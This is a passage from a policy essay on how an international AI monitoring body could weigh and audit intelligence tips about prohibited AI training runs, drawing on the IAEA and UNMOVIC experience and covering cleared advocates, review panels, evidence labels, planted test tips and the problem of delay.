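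A ban on research is even harder to enforce under this rule. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", so an intercepted conversation might be the only sign of such work.

The body could still use the intercept to decide whom to interview and where to search. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may produce records that the body can cite. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a group that wanted to test its method properly would need more chips, which would make it easier to find. The provider could also publish the intercept under its own name. If the danger seemed urgent, the head of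 the body could warn the council in confidence, as long as he or she made clear that the warning rested on intelligence.

Some real violations would still go unreported, but that is worth accepting in a body whose main members are rivals, because a state falsely accused in public might never let inspectors in again. If a suspicion stays private, it can lead to another visit.

### Letting the accused state answer

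Other rules would let the body cite secret evidence in public but give the accused state some way to challenge it. Some national courts appoint lawyers with security clearance, who can see secret evidence and argue against it without telling their client what it is. An advocate for the inspected state could ask how the provider got a document, who had held it and whether two reports shared an origin. A competent advocate would probably have shown that the Niger papers were forged.

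An advocate who can't discuss the evidence with the client can't ask for the facts that would refute it. For example, only Iranian officials could have said whether there were two originals of the Kimia Maadan letter. Choosing the advocate would also be hard, because a provider would not clear a citizen of the accused state, and that state would not trust the provider's choice. Both sides might agree on lawyers from third countries, approved in the way that the draft treaty approves inspectors.

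A review panel of mixed nationality could see all the evidence and publish its vote. If experts from the provider's allies and the inspected state's friends agreed, the result would persuade many governments that no single intelligence service could persuade. But a panel of, say, seven people would give seven more people access to the intelligence, and the United States would be very unlikely to show intercepted Chinese communications to an expert from a country close to China. It would share a sanitised version or nothing, and the panel might then split along the same lines as the council.

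The third alternative is to label every finding by its type of evidence, such as the body's own measurements, public records, the state's admissions or information from one provider. Labels are easy to add, reveal very little and let readers discount evidence they distrust. But they don't help the accused state challenge a secret document, and newspapers would leave them out of headlines.

The labels are worth using in every report alongside the removal test. Advocates would be most useful earlier, when the body asks a judge for a warrant based mainly on intelligence, because somebody should argue the other side before any public accusation is made. A mixed panel would be better suited to auditing closed cases, when the sources are older and the provider has less to lose.

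### Checks on providers and staff

Blix never gave a total for the sites his teams had visited on intelligence tips, so nobody can work out how often the tips were right. An AI monitoring body should publish yearly counts of tips, the separate origins behind them, inspections and confirmations. It should not publish these counts by provider, because in a quiet year that might reveal who had reported on whom. The body could tell each provider in confidence whether its tips had proved correct, which is part of the feedback that the Institute for Science and International Security wanted from UNMOVIC. Staff should be careful about judging reliability from small numbers, since two confirmations out of three may be luck.

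The body should set its thresholds before any tip arrives and apply the same ones to every state. It might require a 50 per cent chance that a tip is true before it asks a judge for a warrant, and a 90 per cent chance before it publishes. An auditor could then compare tips with similar grades and check whether inspectors acted as often on tips about allies of the main intelligence providers as on tips about their rivals.

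Equal thresholds cannot correct for tips that states never send, such as those the United States withheld about Israel. The body should therefore reserve some inspections for sites it chooses from its own records. Five of the 20 challenge inspections that the draft treaty allows in a country each year would be a reasonable share.

An auditor could test whether the staff can recognise a forgery by planting false tips that contain a flaw, such as a chip model that did not exist on the date of the document. Scher proposes something similar for catching violators, with sting operations aimed at researchers who might join a secret project and chip owners who might supply one. An auditor could also give each reader a slightly different version of a tip, so that a leaked copy would show which reader had received it.

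The test would have to end before any inspectors left the office. If they went to a real site because of an invented tip, the body would have falsely accused the state, which could then dismiss every later tip as another exercise. The auditor should give the judge a sealed description of each test beforehand, so that the body could prove which tips it had invented.

As a last check on what leaves the body, auditors should log every message to a provider, every copied file and every device that inspectors carry out of a site, and compare the log with what the rules allow. The draft treaty would limit what inspectors pass to the council, but both that limit and an audit would achieve little while the United States and China received everything.

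### Objections

Providers may decide not to use the procedure. A government that wants a rival condemned gets an inspection, and sometimes only a private note that its tip could not be confirmed. It must also answer questions about its sources and accept that its evidence won't appear in public. Some providers would share their best intelligence only with allies, especially intelligence about research, which the body would be least able to act on. But a government that wants to know whether chips are in a warehouse still has a strong reason to send the tip, because it has no other way to get someone inside. The removal test also protects its source better than the IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran did, since nothing from the tip needs to appear in the report.

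Delay is a more serious objection. Scher and colleagues' figures, which assume that chips run at half their top speed, imply that 10,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in a little over a day. Even if the office ordered images on the day the tip arrived and the judge sat the next morning, inspectors would probably need several days to reach the site. They would be too late to stop a first prohibited run, and the operator could have deleted the files. The procedure can still find the cluster, or traces of it, and prevent later runs. For a tip that a run is about to start, the body could ask for a warrant at a lower threshold, perhaps 30 per cent, which the warehouse tip alone would meet. It should apply this exception equally to every state, though the lower threshold would lead inspectors to visit more innocent sites.

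A state that has decided to refuse inspectors will call any procedure biased. Iran objected to forged documents, to Israeli sources and to the IAEA's handling of its secrets, and it would have objected to something in these seven steps too. If the refusing state is the United States or China, nobody can force it to open a building. The other members still have to decide whether to believe a state's reasons for refusing. When the IAEA's Board voted on Iran in June 2025, eleven members abstained. Members of the new body would find it easier to decide if it could show them the sales records, evidence of the cooling towers and the date the state turned inspectors away.
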